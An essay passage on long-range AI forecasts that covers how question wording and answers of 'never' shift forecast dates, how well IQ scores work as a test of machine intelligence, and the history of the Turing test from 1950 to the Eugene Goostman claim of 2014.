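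Averaging the probabilities of two events would produce both mistakes, because the average is higher than the probability of the less likely event and lower than that of the more likely one. A question-writer who adds an easy criterion to a hard one could therefore receive an earlier date, although meeting both criteria cannot happen before meeting the hard one. A panel's dates may therefore break the entailment rules. Surveys of AI researchers appear to contain a large inconsistency of this sort.

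### The weight on "never"

If a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that an event will never happen, the other 70% is spread over possible dates. Her overall median is the year by which 50 of those 70 percentage points have accumulated. Since 50/70 is about 71%, this is the 71st percentile of the dates she would give if she assumed the event will happen at some point. If she gives "never" a probability n, the percentile is 0.5/(1 − n). Replacing 0.5 with 0.25 or 0.75 gives the quartiles.

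| Probability of "never" | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25th percentile | 50th | 75th |
| 10% | 28th | 56th | 83rd |
| 20% | 31st | 63rd | 94th |
| 30% | 36th | 71st | never |
| 40% | 42nd | 83rd | never |
| 60% | 63rd | never | never |

Suppose a forecaster thinks the event has a 70% chance of ever happening. If it does happen, she gives a 50% chance that it comes before 2040 and a 71% chance that it comes before 2060. Her overall probability reaches 50% around 2060, so that is her answer. If a new definition convinces her that the event is certain to happen eventually, her answer becomes 2040, even though she may have learned nothing about the speed of progress. She would have given 2040 all along to a survey that asked her to assume the event occurs. Current forecasts include medians of both kinds, and comparing one kind with the other makes the forecast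 date seem to move by decades.

As the table shows, "never" distorts the late end of the range most. When its share falls from 20% to zero, the lower quartile moves only from the 31st percentile to the 25th, but the upper quartile moves from the 94th to the 75th, and the last few percentiles of a forecast can cover many years. The same arithmetic applies to a panel in which a fifth of the members answer "never", as long as the years they later name are spread like the other members' answers. This pattern fits the last rewording of Social 6, when the late answers moved much further than the early ones.

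Respondents can also put probability on "never" because they are unsure what the question means. Suppose a respondent is sure that machines will solve puzzles one day, but thinks there is a 30% chance that the organisers mean conscious machines, which she believes are impossible. She should put 30% on "never", the same as someone who understands the question but has a 30% doubt about the technology.

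### The same event described in more detail

Apart from those who made the mistakes with "and" and "or", the respondents so far have reasoned correctly, and their dates moved because the event did, or because their reading of it did. Psychologists have studied a stranger effect, in which the event stays the same and a fuller description changes its judged probability. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. To judge a hypothesis H against an alternative A, a person weighs the evidence, or support, that comes to mind for each:

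judged probability of H = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

Listing the possibilities that H contains, which psychologists call *unpacking*, can raise s(H) by reminding people of some they had forgotten and making others more prominent. If s(H) is 2 and s(A) is 3, the judged probability of H is 40%. If unpacking raises s(H) to 3, that probability rises to 50%. Unpacking the alternative lowers it. By this theory, a question that listed several ways of building an intelligent machine by 2040 could raise a respondent's answer from 40% to 50%, making 2040 their 50% year. A question that listed the obstacles could make that year later.

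Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested the theory on doctors in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995). They gave 59 junior hospital doctors at Stanford a short description of a 22-year-old actress with abdominal pain. Half, chosen at random, divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that added appendicitis and two other diagnoses. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. Those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" an average total of 69%. The average probability of gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

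Another of their experiments is closer to forecasting because it concerned periods of time. Fifty-two expert physicians at Tel Aviv University read about a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack, and each estimated the chance of one outcome. The average estimates were 14% for dying during the admission, 26% for surviving it but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer. Exactly one of these must happen, so the chances should total 100%, but the averages add up to 164%. When medical students in Toronto judged only survival or death in hospital, one group gave survival 78% and another gave death 21%, for a total of 99%, so the doctors had not simply exaggerated whatever the researchers asked about.

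If a survey asked one group how likely a machine was to arrive in the 2030s, another group about the 2040s, and so on, the probabilities they gave might also add up to more than 100%. RAND's second-round form avoided this because each respondent had to divide exactly 100 points among the periods.

Totals above 100% may have a simpler explanation, though. According to *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), random errors in recall are enough to produce them. Suppose these errors pull every estimate towards 50%, so that a true probability p is estimated on average as 0.8p + 0.1. Four outcomes with a 25% chance each are then estimated at 30% each, for a total of 120%. Two outcomes with chances of 80% and 20% are estimated at 74% and 26%, which still total 100%. The model in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, in which a person bases each estimate on a limited number of mental samples, also predicts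 that the excess grows with the number of outcomes and vanishes when there are only two.

Noise of this kind doesn't explain why anyone would give a different answer to a single question when its description lists some examples. The effect of listing examples matters more for forecasters, because they nearly always face a single question, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

### Experiments in which unpacking failed or backfired

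Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, gave 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States a series of questions with and without examples. One question described Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves stuffed animals, and asked how likely it was that she hated some types of pets. Other students were asked about "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". Across all the questions, the average answer was 56.2% with no example, 57.3% with a typical example such as tarantulas, and 44.6% with an atypical one such as horses. The lower average for atypical examples conflicts with support theory, which says that naming examples, or "unpacking", can raise a probability or leave it unchanged, but not lower it.

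Some students instead memorised a list of words that included the example, then answered the question without it. Their averages were about 55% for both typical and atypical examples, so the example had an effect only as part of the question. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski also pointed out that Tversky and a colleague had three times predicted a rise from unpacking within a single description but observed it only twice.

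Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, again found that typical examples had no effect and atypical ones lowered probability judgements. They suggested that people consider the examples in a question instead of those they would have thought of unprompted. A person who reads "death from a disease" thinks of common fatal diseases, but "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" brings less common causes to mind, so death from disease seems less likely. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, reported conditions in which separate estimates for the parts of an event also add up to too little, totalling less than 100%.

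The variety of examples in a question also affects estimates. In Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai's *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, some participants estimated the chance that an Italian businessman would travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city", and others the chance that he would travel to "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city". Over four experiments with 1,115 participants, varied examples like the second set led to higher estimates. The researchers considered that someone who reads only eastern examples might take the question to be about eastern Europe, which would make a lower estimate correct. To make this reading less likely, they spelled out the alternative, "as opposed to not travelling to any European city". Writers of forecast questions could likewise say what would count as the event not having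 happened.

A respondent who names a year is also estimating a length of time, and mentioning particular steps of a task, known as unpacking, can raise or lower such estimates. In *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas asked 152 students how long they would take to format a dictionary entry on a computer. The average was 8.5 minutes when the question mentioned no particular step, 6.2 minutes when it mentioned a quick step, adding italics and boldface, and 12.7 minutes when it mentioned a slow one, inserting phonetic characters. After adjustment for computer skills, only the fall to 6.2 was statistically reliable. In another experiment, students estimated how long they would take to get ready for a date after jogging. They gave longer times when the question mentioned a step at the start, taking off their running clothes, than when it mentioned one at the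 end, putting on their chosen outfit. Mentioning typical steps, a shower and getting dressed, made no reliable difference.

If the same happens with forecasts of technology, a detailed definition could make the date earlier or later depending on how forecasters are asked to answer. A list of routes to an intelligent machine might raise the chance they give of one existing by 2040, which makes the date earlier. But forecasters asked to name a year might choose a later one if the definition lists slow steps. This is speculative, because students estimating how many minutes their own work will take are a poor model for experts forecasting decades of work by other people. It is also hard to predict effects that depend on whether an example is typical when the event has never happened.

 

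### Isolating the effect of the wording

To measure the effect of a rewording, organisers can draw all their respondents from one population and randomly give each person one of the two wordings. Everyone answers at the same time and in the same format, without seeing anyone else's answers. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in expertise, optimism and everything else, including qualities the organisers didn't think to measure. If the dates differ by more than chance would explain, the wording is responsible. The Stanford comparison by Redelmeier and colleagues used this design. Each doctor saw only one list, so no doctor could have changed their mind between the two.

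Forecasts can be compared even when some forecasters answer "never". Redelmeier and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the answers together and checks whether those from one group tend to rank higher. In a survey of dates, "never" ranks after every year.

Comparing two wordings requires large groups. If dates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 years, the median of 15 answers has a standard error of about 6.5 years, and the difference between two such medians has a standard error of about 9 years. Two panels of RAND's size could easily differ by five years even if they answered identical questions. The median shifted by the same amount when Social 6 was last reworded. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 2.5 years would take about 200 people per wording.

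The organisers could recruit fewer people by asking everyone both questions, but a person who has just answered one may adjust the other answer to match. If the organisers randomise the order, they can still compare the two wordings using only each person's first answer, which the other question hasn't influenced. They can then use the second answers to check whether people keep their dates consistent when they can see both questions.

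The experiment measures the total effect of the rewording, which may combine several of the causes above. Three additions would help to separate them. The organisers could ask respondents what they took the question to cover, as Hadjichristidis and colleagues did when they asked participants whether specific items belonged to the category in their questions about travel and other topics. They could ask for the probability of "never" separately from the dates. They could also give a third group a longer description of the same event, so that any difference from the short description would come from how people respond to detail.

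To measure the effect of the answer format as well, organisers should vary it independently of the wording. *Medicine in words and numbers*, a survey about medical cases, did this by combining short and long lists of diagnoses with three response scales. The estimates added up to more than 100% on every scale, and the excess was larger with the long lists. A forecasting survey with two wordings and two formats would need four groups. Organisers could then compare how far a new definition moves the date when respondents name a year and when they state the chance of the event by a given year.

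## IQ scores as the test

In its last forecast, the RAND automation panel gave a median date of 1990 for a machine that could respond to IQ-test questions printed in English and score above 150. Machines have since taken many IQ tests, but the date on which the forecast came true depends on which tests count, how much help the machine may have with the questions, and what a score of 150 means for a machine.

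### What a score above 150 means

An IQ test has two parts, as MIT Technology Review's *IQ Test Result: Advanced AI Machine Matches Four-Year-Old Child's Score* (2015) explains: a set of questions, and a database of results from people who have already answered them. A count of correct answers means little until someone compares it with the results of the test-taker's age group, called the norm group. Most modern tests turn the person's position in that group into a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone whose result lies z standard deviations above the average has

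IQ = 100 + 15z

A score of 150 is therefore 3.33 standard deviations above the average. If scores follow a bell curve, about 1 person in 2,300 does better.

Not every IQ test uses a standard deviation of 15. The version of the Stanford–Binet test current in 1964 used 16, which makes scores above 150 less rare, at about 1 person in 1,100. The Cattell scale, long popular in Britain, uses 24, and about 1 person in 54 scores above 150. A score of 150 on that scale is equivalent to about 131 on a scale with a standard deviation of 15. The RAND item didn't name a scale, so respondents could have had very different levels of performance in mind.

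Scores this high also rest on very little data. Suppose a publisher tests 2,000 people, 200 in each of ten age groups. It should expect fewer than one person to score above 150, and eleven out of twelve age groups of that size to contain nobody at that level. The publisher therefore has to extend the bell curve beyond the people it has tested, and near the top of the scale one more correct answer can add several points. Five points either side of 150 make a large difference to how rare a score is, since about 1 person in 740 scores above 145 and about 1 in 8,100 above 155.

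A more basic difficulty is that a machine doesn't belong to any age group. Early IQ tests divided a child's "mental age" by actual age and multiplied by 100. By that formula, a program written a year ago that performs like a child of eighteen months has an IQ of 150, which will fall to 75 next year if nobody improves the program. Modern scales avoid this problem only by comparing the machine with a norm group of people, which someone has to choose. The system in MIT Technology Review's article took a verbal test for young children and did about as well as an average four-year-old. Its IQ is about 100 if the norm group is four-year-olds, but it has no meaningful score if the norm group is adults.

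### A program for geometric analogies

A program that could solve one kind of IQ-test item already existed when the RAND panel was answering its questionnaires. Thomas Evans wrote it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the early 1960s and called it ANALOGY. Each item shows three figures, A, B and C, and the test-taker chooses which of five further figures relates to C as B relates to A.

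In a simple item of this type, figure A shows a small triangle inside a large circle, and figure B shows the same triangle to the left of the same circle. Figure C shows a small square inside a large hexagon. ANALOGY would work through the item roughly as follows.

1. A person describes every figure to the program as a list of lines and curves with their positions. The program groups these into objects, so that it has a triangle and a circle for figure A.
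2. It works out how the objects in each figure are related. The triangle is inside the circle in A and to the left of it in B. It also compares objects between figures, and finds that neither the triangle nor the circle has changed in size or orientation.
3. It writes a rule that turns A into B: the triangle moves from inside the circle to its left, and nothing else changes.
4. It tries to make the same rule turn C into each of the five answers, deleting details that don't fit. For an answer with the square to the left of the hexagon, it only has to delete the names of the shapes. If the square is above the hexagon, it must also delete the direction. If the square has vanished, it must give up the claim that both objects survive.
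5. It chooses the answer that let it keep the most detail, which is the square to the left of the hexagon.

*What is Artificial Intelligence?* (Bringsjord and Schimanski, 2003) describes ANALOGY as the largest Lisp program anywhere in the mid-1960s. But ANALOGY did not process the drawings itself, because a person had already converted them into lists. That conversion was the part of the task that the optimistic minority on the RAND panel had in mind when it predicted that researchers would solve pattern recognition within twenty years. ANALOGY also solved only one type of item, so it could not have taken a whole IQ test.

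In later decades, mostly psychologists wrote programs of this sort, to find out how people solve the items. One such project matters for the forecast because it dates from 1990. Patricia Carpenter and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built two programs for Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which each item is a grid of patterns with one missing. The better program performed like the best college students in their sample. But it too worked from coded descriptions of the patterns, and the best students in one university sample don't necessarily score as high as the top one in a thousand people.

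### A student project with an average IQ

By 2003, a program could get an ordinary adult score on several complete IQ tests. Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, describe about 960 lines of Perl code that a third-year undergraduate wrote in a quarter of a semester. They noticed that IQ tests use a small number of question types, and listed nine. The program handled two of them properly, completing a sequence and finding a group of letters that completes several words.

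The program identified the type of question by its keywords. If the text contained "insert", "what" or "which" together with "number", "digit", "sequence" or "series", the program treated it as a sequence question. It then checked for common patterns, such as adding or multiplying by a fixed number each time, and calculated the next term. For word questions, it searched a list of 25,143 words. One example asks what completes the first word and starts the second in "wi..nt". Such a search can find "de" (wide, dent), but also "re" (wire, rent) and "se" (wise, sent), so the program could give a defensible answer and still be marked wrong.

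| Test | Program's score | Stated human average |
|---|---|---|
| A.C.E. I.Q. Test | 108 | 100 |
| Eysenck's tests 1 to 8 | 107.5, 107.5, 101, 103.25, 107.5, 95, 112.5, 110 | 90–110 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 | 80–120 |
| Testedich.de | 84 | 100 |
| I.Q. Test from Norway | 60 | 100 |
| Average of all twelve | 96.27 | 92–108 |

The average of 96 depends heavily on the choice of tests. Eight of the twelve are by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, and the program averaged about 106 on those and 78 on the other four. Sanghi and Dowe remarked that it would be rather abnormal for anyone to score over 120 on one test and under 50 on another, and their program's range of more than 50 points is not far from that. The program did well on tests that emphasised mathematics and logic, and badly on tests that emphasised general knowledge and language.

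The program also had two kinds of help that a person doesn't get. Someone retyped most of the questions into a form it could process, so that "wi..nt" became "2-wi-nt". And where the program could not take a question, for example because it involved a picture, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the score it would get on average by guessing. A person can guess too, but has to answer the question to get any marks. In a test of 40 questions with four options each, a program that could not read 24 of them would still receive six marks for those.

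Under the RAND panel's wording, the retyping is the more serious problem, because a small change in the phrasing of a printed question was enough to make this program fail. The program also never scored close to 150.

### Should IQ tests define artificial intelligence?

In the same year, Bringsjord and Schimanski published a paper that drew a far more favourable conclusion about tests. They proposed defining the field of artificial intelligence as the attempt to build systems that do well on established tests of intelligence and mental ability. They expected readers to find this "preposterously narrow", and replied that some of the tests are much richer than people think. Their proposal covered tests of creativity and mechanical ability as well as ordinary IQ tests, so a program that could only complete number sequences would not have satisfied it.

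Dimiter Dobrev, a Bulgarian computer scientist, has since suggested something closer to the RAND item. He would give programs a specially designed test, call the result the program's IQ, and count every program above a chosen level as AI, much as a university admits candidates who pass its entrance examination. This test needs no norm group, but without one the score is not an IQ in the usual sense. The choice of pass mark also determines when AI counts as having arrived.

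In 2011 the victory of IBM's Watson program in the television quiz *Jeopardy!* prompted the psychologist Douglas Detterman to challenge computer scientists to submit their machines to real IQ tests. He offered to have the editorial board of the journal *Intelligence* help compile a new battery of tests. At the first level, programmers could know the types of question in advance. Detterman wrote that only a computer that passed the second level, where programmers did not have this information, "could be said to be truly intelligent". He doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon.

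Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that the Perl program had in effect taken up Detterman's challenge eight years earlier. They agreed with him that IQ tests were better for assessing machines than chess, quiz shows or any other test that AI researchers had developed. But they argued that if 960 lines of code could reach an average score, something was wrong with using these tests on computers. Psychologists could easily find questions that the program would fail, but programmers would then improve it, and the psychologists would have to look for new questions.

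They compared the outcome to a CAPTCHA, the distorted letters that websites ask visitors to read to keep out automated programs. A good CAPTCHA separates people from the machines of its day, but that doesn't make it a measure of intelligence. A battery of tests that its authors revise whenever machines catch up is also useless for a forecast, because "above 150" would refer to a different test after each revision.

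Their second argument is statistical. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this with a general factor, g, and say that a test has a high g loading if it correlates strongly with that factor. Series completion is such a test, so even a few minutes of it gives evidence about abilities it doesn't directly measure. But these correlations were found in people, and, as Dowe and Hernández-Orallo write, "there is no normative population of machines". A programmer can write a program that solves the hard items and fails the easy ones. In 2012, computers could complete series easily but had difficulty reading distorted letters, which people do without thinking.

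This undermines the inference from a test score to other abilities. The RAND item can still be settled, because the panel asked for a score, not for what it would indicate in a person. A machine can score above 150 on human norms even if the number has lost most of its usual meaning.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo wanted tests whose difficulty doesn't depend on how any population performs. Hernández-Orallo had already helped design one, the C-test. Each item is a sequence, and its difficulty is roughly the number of instructions in the shortest program that generates it. The test used items of difficulty 7 to 14, because easier ones looked trivial and the designers struggled with harder ones. People's results correlated strongly with their results on IQ tests, but the Perl program could score slightly better than people on the C-test too. The mathematical definition of difficulty had not produced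 a test that was hard for a simple machine, so the two researchers concluded that a test for machines would have to assume much less about the test-taker.

A program did reach the RAND panel's number at about this time, in 2012. Gizmag, a technology news site, reported that programs for non-verbal IQ items had generally scored below 100 until Claes Strannegård, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wrote one that scored 150. The items were number sequences and matrices that require reasoning rather than knowledge. The sequence 2, 7, 1, 8, for example, would be unacceptable because solving it requires recognising the digits of the mathematical constant e. The program could therefore score 150 without reading any English. The system that matched a four-year-old on a verbal test came three years later. The two results are compatible, since the first program specialised in patterns and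 the second had to answer questions about everyday things.

### Language models and the ten abilities of *A Definition of AGI*

Nobody has to retype a verbal question for a large language model, so these models meet the RAND panel's condition about English much better than any earlier program. But they learn from enormous quantities of text, which may include published IQ tests and their answers. A psychologist would not accept the score of a person who had studied the answer key, because the norms come from people who had not. Detterman's distinction between known and unknown questions is therefore more important for a language model than it was for the Perl program, and a convincing score requires items that have never been published.

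Diagrams raise the old question of how much help to allow. A tester who describes a matrix in words does the work that Evans did for ANALOGY. Sanghi and Dowe worried in 2003 that defining a picture symbolically might help the program too much. If the tester supplies the image instead, the model has to see the pattern before it can reason about it, and a wrong answer doesn't show whether the seeing or the reasoning failed.

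*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) bases its definition of machine intelligence on human testing but does not use a single IQ score. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, it uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of studies of which test results correlate. The theory has three levels: a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

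Hendrycks and colleagues took ten components from the middle level and gave each a weight of 10%. A system that scores 100% is an AGI. GPT-4, the OpenAI model of 2023, scored 27%:

| Component | GPT-4's score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 |
| Reading and writing | 6 |
| Mathematics | 4 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 |
| Working memory | 2 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 |
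| Visual processing | 0 |
| Auditory processing | 0 |
| Speed | 3 |

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 58%. GPT-5 scored 4 for visual processing, 6 for auditory processing, and the same as GPT-4 for retrieval and speed. Its combined score on the other six components was 41 out of 60, up from GPT-4's 20. OpenAI and its competitors have released considerably stronger models since, so these figures show progress up to 2025, not the abilities of machines in late 2026.

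Unlike an IQ, this score isn't a rank, so it doesn't depend on the sparse norms at 150 or require an age group for the machine. A machine could pass this test and fail the RAND item, or the reverse. This test sets a lower standard in one way, since a well-educated adult need not be anywhere near the top 1 in 1,000, but it also requires following speech and remembering next week what was learned today, which no printed IQ test does.

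The psychologist Kevin McGrew's version of the theory has sixteen broad abilities, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues excludes six physical or sensory ones, including touch and smell. Leaving these out is reasonable for software, but a forecaster who cares about robots might include them.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the ten-part structure because psychological theory fixed it in advance, so nobody can see how a favoured system performs and then drop the abilities it lacks without declaring a change to the definition. But people in the AI debate did decide how to adapt the tests to machines, how to weight them and who certifies the result, and the paper asks them to disclose those decisions. Covering ten areas also doesn't show that a system can cope with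 unfamiliar conditions in any of them.

Equal weighting has attracted the most criticism. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% for speed and zero for storing long-term memories. Its speed still earns 9 points out of 100, although Reynolds doubts that something unable to retain new information between sessions deserves to be called generally intelligent. He adds that many models already have this weakness and compensate with very long inputs or with external records that imitate memory. He also objects that the framework tests each system only once. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* keeps the ten components but replaces the ordinary average with a measure that accounts for how uneven the scores are. A simple measure of this kind is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so GPT-4's zeros would reduce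 its total from 27% to zero.

The weights make no difference to a forecast of AGI, though, because a system reaches 100% only when it has full marks in every component, so the date depends on the slowest one. They do matter to anyone who uses the total to measure the distance left. GPT-4 and GPT-5 came out 29 months apart, and a straight line through their totals reaches 100% in late 2028, but one through their scores for speed never rises above 3 out of 10. Two points are far too few for a real forecast, but they show that extrapolating the total can give a completely different answer from extrapolating the components.

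### Was the RAND panel right about 1990?

The panel's wording is ambiguous in at least three ways. "Standard IQ tests" could mean a few types of question, one complete test, or several tests with different content. The definition of "comprehends" requires the machine to respond to printed English, but it is unclear whether a person may first retype the questions or describe the diagrams. "Above 150" could refer to the machine's best result or to its result on every test, and the scale is unspecified. Reading these terms more strictly changes the date.

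| Reading | Date | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The level of very good students on one matrix test, with coded input | 1990 | The program read no English, and the students were not a norm group |
| A score of 150 on non-verbal items | 2012 | It read no English, and 150 is not above 150 |
| Above 150 on verbal questions, typed in without changes | Probably between 2023 and 2026 | The model may have learned the answers beforehand |
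| Above 150 on several complete tests, with diagrams supplied as images and no help | Probably 2025 or later | Few people in any norm group score this high |

The last two dates are estimates based partly on the component scores. GPT-4 scored zero for both on-the-spot reasoning and visual processing, so it is unlikely to have reached 150 on a test full of diagrams. GPT-5 scored 4 out of 10 for visual processing, so it is unclear whether it reached 150.

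The first reading stretches the question too far, although it would make the median exactly right. A program that works from a coded description doesn't respond to printed questions. The same objection applies to 2012. A respondent who read the form literally in January 1964 would most naturally have imagined a machine that receives the test paper and answers it. That interpretation puts the date in the 2020s, which makes the panel's median more than thirty years too early.

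It is fair to allow a forecast this long some error. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, graded predictions from 16 documents, including Gordon and Helmer's report, and counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the predicted interval. The IQ forecast looked 26 years ahead, so it would succeed if the machine arrived between about 1982 and 1998. The machine arrived in that window only on the most generous reading. The 2012 program also came after the panel's upper quartile, 2000, and just after 2011, the year by which a typical respondent would have been 90% confident of the machine's arrival if the study's usual ratio applied.

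One late event doesn't prove that the panel judged its chances badly. Mullins found that long-term forecasts as a whole were as likely to be too late as too early. But even after two rewordings, the question left more room for disagreement about what would count than the panel showed about the date. The readings in the table are more than thirty years apart, while the middle half of the panel's answers covered only sixteen years.

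## Answering questions and conversing in English as the test

The RAND panel's IQ machine had to respond to questions printed in English. When the panel filled in its questionnaires, some programs could already do this for one narrow subject. But that requirement could also mean conversing about anything for hours without a careful judge detecting the machine, and nobody has yet shown that a machine can do that.

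### Question-answering programs of the early 1960s

In 1961, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory presented BASEBALL, a program that answered questions about one season of American League games, such as "Where did the Red Sox play on July 7?"

1. It looked up the words in a dictionary, which listed "Red Sox" as a team and "where" as an unknown place.
2. It grouped the words into phrases and worked out the grammar, which mattered for questions about which of two teams had beaten the other.
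3. It turned the question into a list of requirements: place unknown, team Red Sox, month July, day 7.
4. It searched its table of games for an entry that fitted the list, and printed the place.

BASEBALL could not handle questions containing words such as "and", "not" or "most". In a *Fortune* article, *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) still counted it among the more important projects in artificial intelligence. He also described SAD SAM, a program that built a model of a family and could answer a question about how Susie Smith was related to Joe and Oscar Brown.

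Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT, which he finished at MIT in 1964, solved algebra problems. In one of them, the number of customers Tom gets is twice the square of 20 per cent of the number of advertisements he runs, and he runs 45. STUDENT broke the problem into short statements and treated "the number of customers Tom gets" as one unknown, x, and "the number of advertisements he runs" as another, y. This gave it two equations:

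x = 2 × (0.2 × y)² and y = 45

Since 20 per cent of 45 is 9, the square of 9 is 81, and twice 81 is 162, Tom gets 162 customers. The program needed no information about customers or advertising, and would have given the same answer with other nouns in their place. Kurzweil (2001), in *Turing's Prophecy*, repeats a report that STUDENT and Evans's ANALOGY could outperform most high school students, presumably on the kinds of problem the programs were built to solve.

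Both programs responded to questions in English, so they arguably met the RAND panel's definition of comprehension, but the panel also required a score above 150 on IQ tests. BASEBALL would have scored close to zero, and STUDENT could at best have solved a few suitably phrased arithmetic items. Some members of the automation panel may well have known about BASEBALL, but the median respondent still put the IQ machine 26 years away.

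Conversation was harder to define. Marvin Minsky of MIT told Burck that in ten years "we may have something with which we can carry on a reasonable conversation". He thought it might take five years if researchers worked hard, and might never happen if they loafed. Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, expected that in twenty years or so businessmen would discuss problems with computers almost as they did with employees. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. If those exchanges count as reasonable conversation, it arrived in less than Minsky's ten years. The kind of conversation Samuel described probably dates from the 2020s.

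### Turing's forecasts of 1950 and 1952

In the article that introduced the imitation game, Turing said he believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers to play it well. The computers would have a storage capacity of about 10⁹, and an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning.

An interrogator who guesses is right half the time, so a machine that nobody could distinguish from a person would fool people in 50% of games. Turing forecast a machine that would fool them in at least 30%. His standard was how often the interrogator goes wrong in the original game between a man and a woman, and he didn't present 30% as a pass mark.

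Turing measured storage in binary digits, so 10⁹ is about 125 megabytes. LLaMa-3.1-405B, a language model that later did very well in the game, has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at 16 binary digits each take up about 6,500 times that much storage. Later tests did not apply the storage condition, although on a strict reading it is part of the forecast.

Two years later Turing, the mathematician Max Newman and two others discussed thinking machines on BBC radio, in *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952). They considered a different version of the game, in which a jury questioned one hidden contestant at a time, sometimes a machine and sometimes a man. The jurors were not to be experts on machines, and the machine had to fool a considerable proportion of them. Newman supposed that it would be a long time before a machine stood any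 chance if no questions were barred. Turing agreed and estimated "at least 100 years", as quoted in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025).

In 1950 Turing gave a date of about 2000, and in 1952 he gave 2052 or later. He may have become more pessimistic, but the two estimates could also be consistent, because they were for different tests. The first was for partial success after five minutes of questioning. The second answered Newman's question about a contest in which the jury could ask anything and no one had mentioned a time limit.

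### The Loebner Prize, the 2029 bet and Eugene Goostman

The Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots, ran from 1991 to 2019, with conversations lasting between 5 and 25 minutes depending on the year. The best program each year won a bronze medal, regardless of how well it performed. According to Temtsin and colleagues, a program that fooled half the judges in a three-player game would win a silver medal and $25,000, and one that passed a version requiring a robotic body would win a gold medal and $100,000. No program won silver or gold.

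In the first Loebner Prize contest, in 1991, the organisers limited each conversation to a single topic, and the winning program's topic was "whimsical conversation". The computer scientist Stuart Shieber objected that this topic made nonsense look acceptable, and that the contest rewarded tricks for hiding a program's weaknesses. A prediction that a program would win the Loebner Prize would have come true that year, but a prediction that one would win the silver medal would not have come true before the contest was discontinued.

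In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. According to *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), each of three judges interviews each of four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours, making 24 hours of interviews in one trial. The candidates may invent their life histories. A committee with one member from each side and a neutral third member chooses the judges, who need no particular expertise but may not use machine intelligence.

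To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people. This second requirement is hard to meet, because real people will often fail it when someone else seems more human.

The general rules call for at least three trials in a session but don't specify how many of them the computer must pass. If the judges cannot distinguish a machine from the people at all, and the machine passes 60% of its trials, it has a 94% chance of passing at least one trial in three but only a 22% chance of passing all three. The number the committee chooses could therefore change the probable date of success a great deal.

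The best-known claim that a program had passed the Turing test came in June 2014, at a London event for the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death. Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced 10 of 30 judges (33%) that it was human after five-minute conversations. The organisers announced that it had passed because it had exceeded the 30% threshold. If it had convinced two fewer judges, its result would have been 27%.

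Temtsin and colleagues object that the organisers turned Turing's forecast into a pass mark. They also suggest that judges may have made allowances for the character's age and background, since a boy writing in a foreign language can plausibly misunderstand a question. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil posted a transcript of his own, found the program lacking and did not accept that the event affected his $20,000 bet, although it favoured his side. He expected a long period of dubious claims.

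By the standard Mullins used for long-term forecasts, Turing's fifty-year prediction is correct if the event happened between 1985 and 2015. The Goostman event falls just inside that period. Anyone who rejects it has to date the event to the controlled tests of the 2020s, which makes the forecast wrong.

### Jones and Bergen's three-party tests

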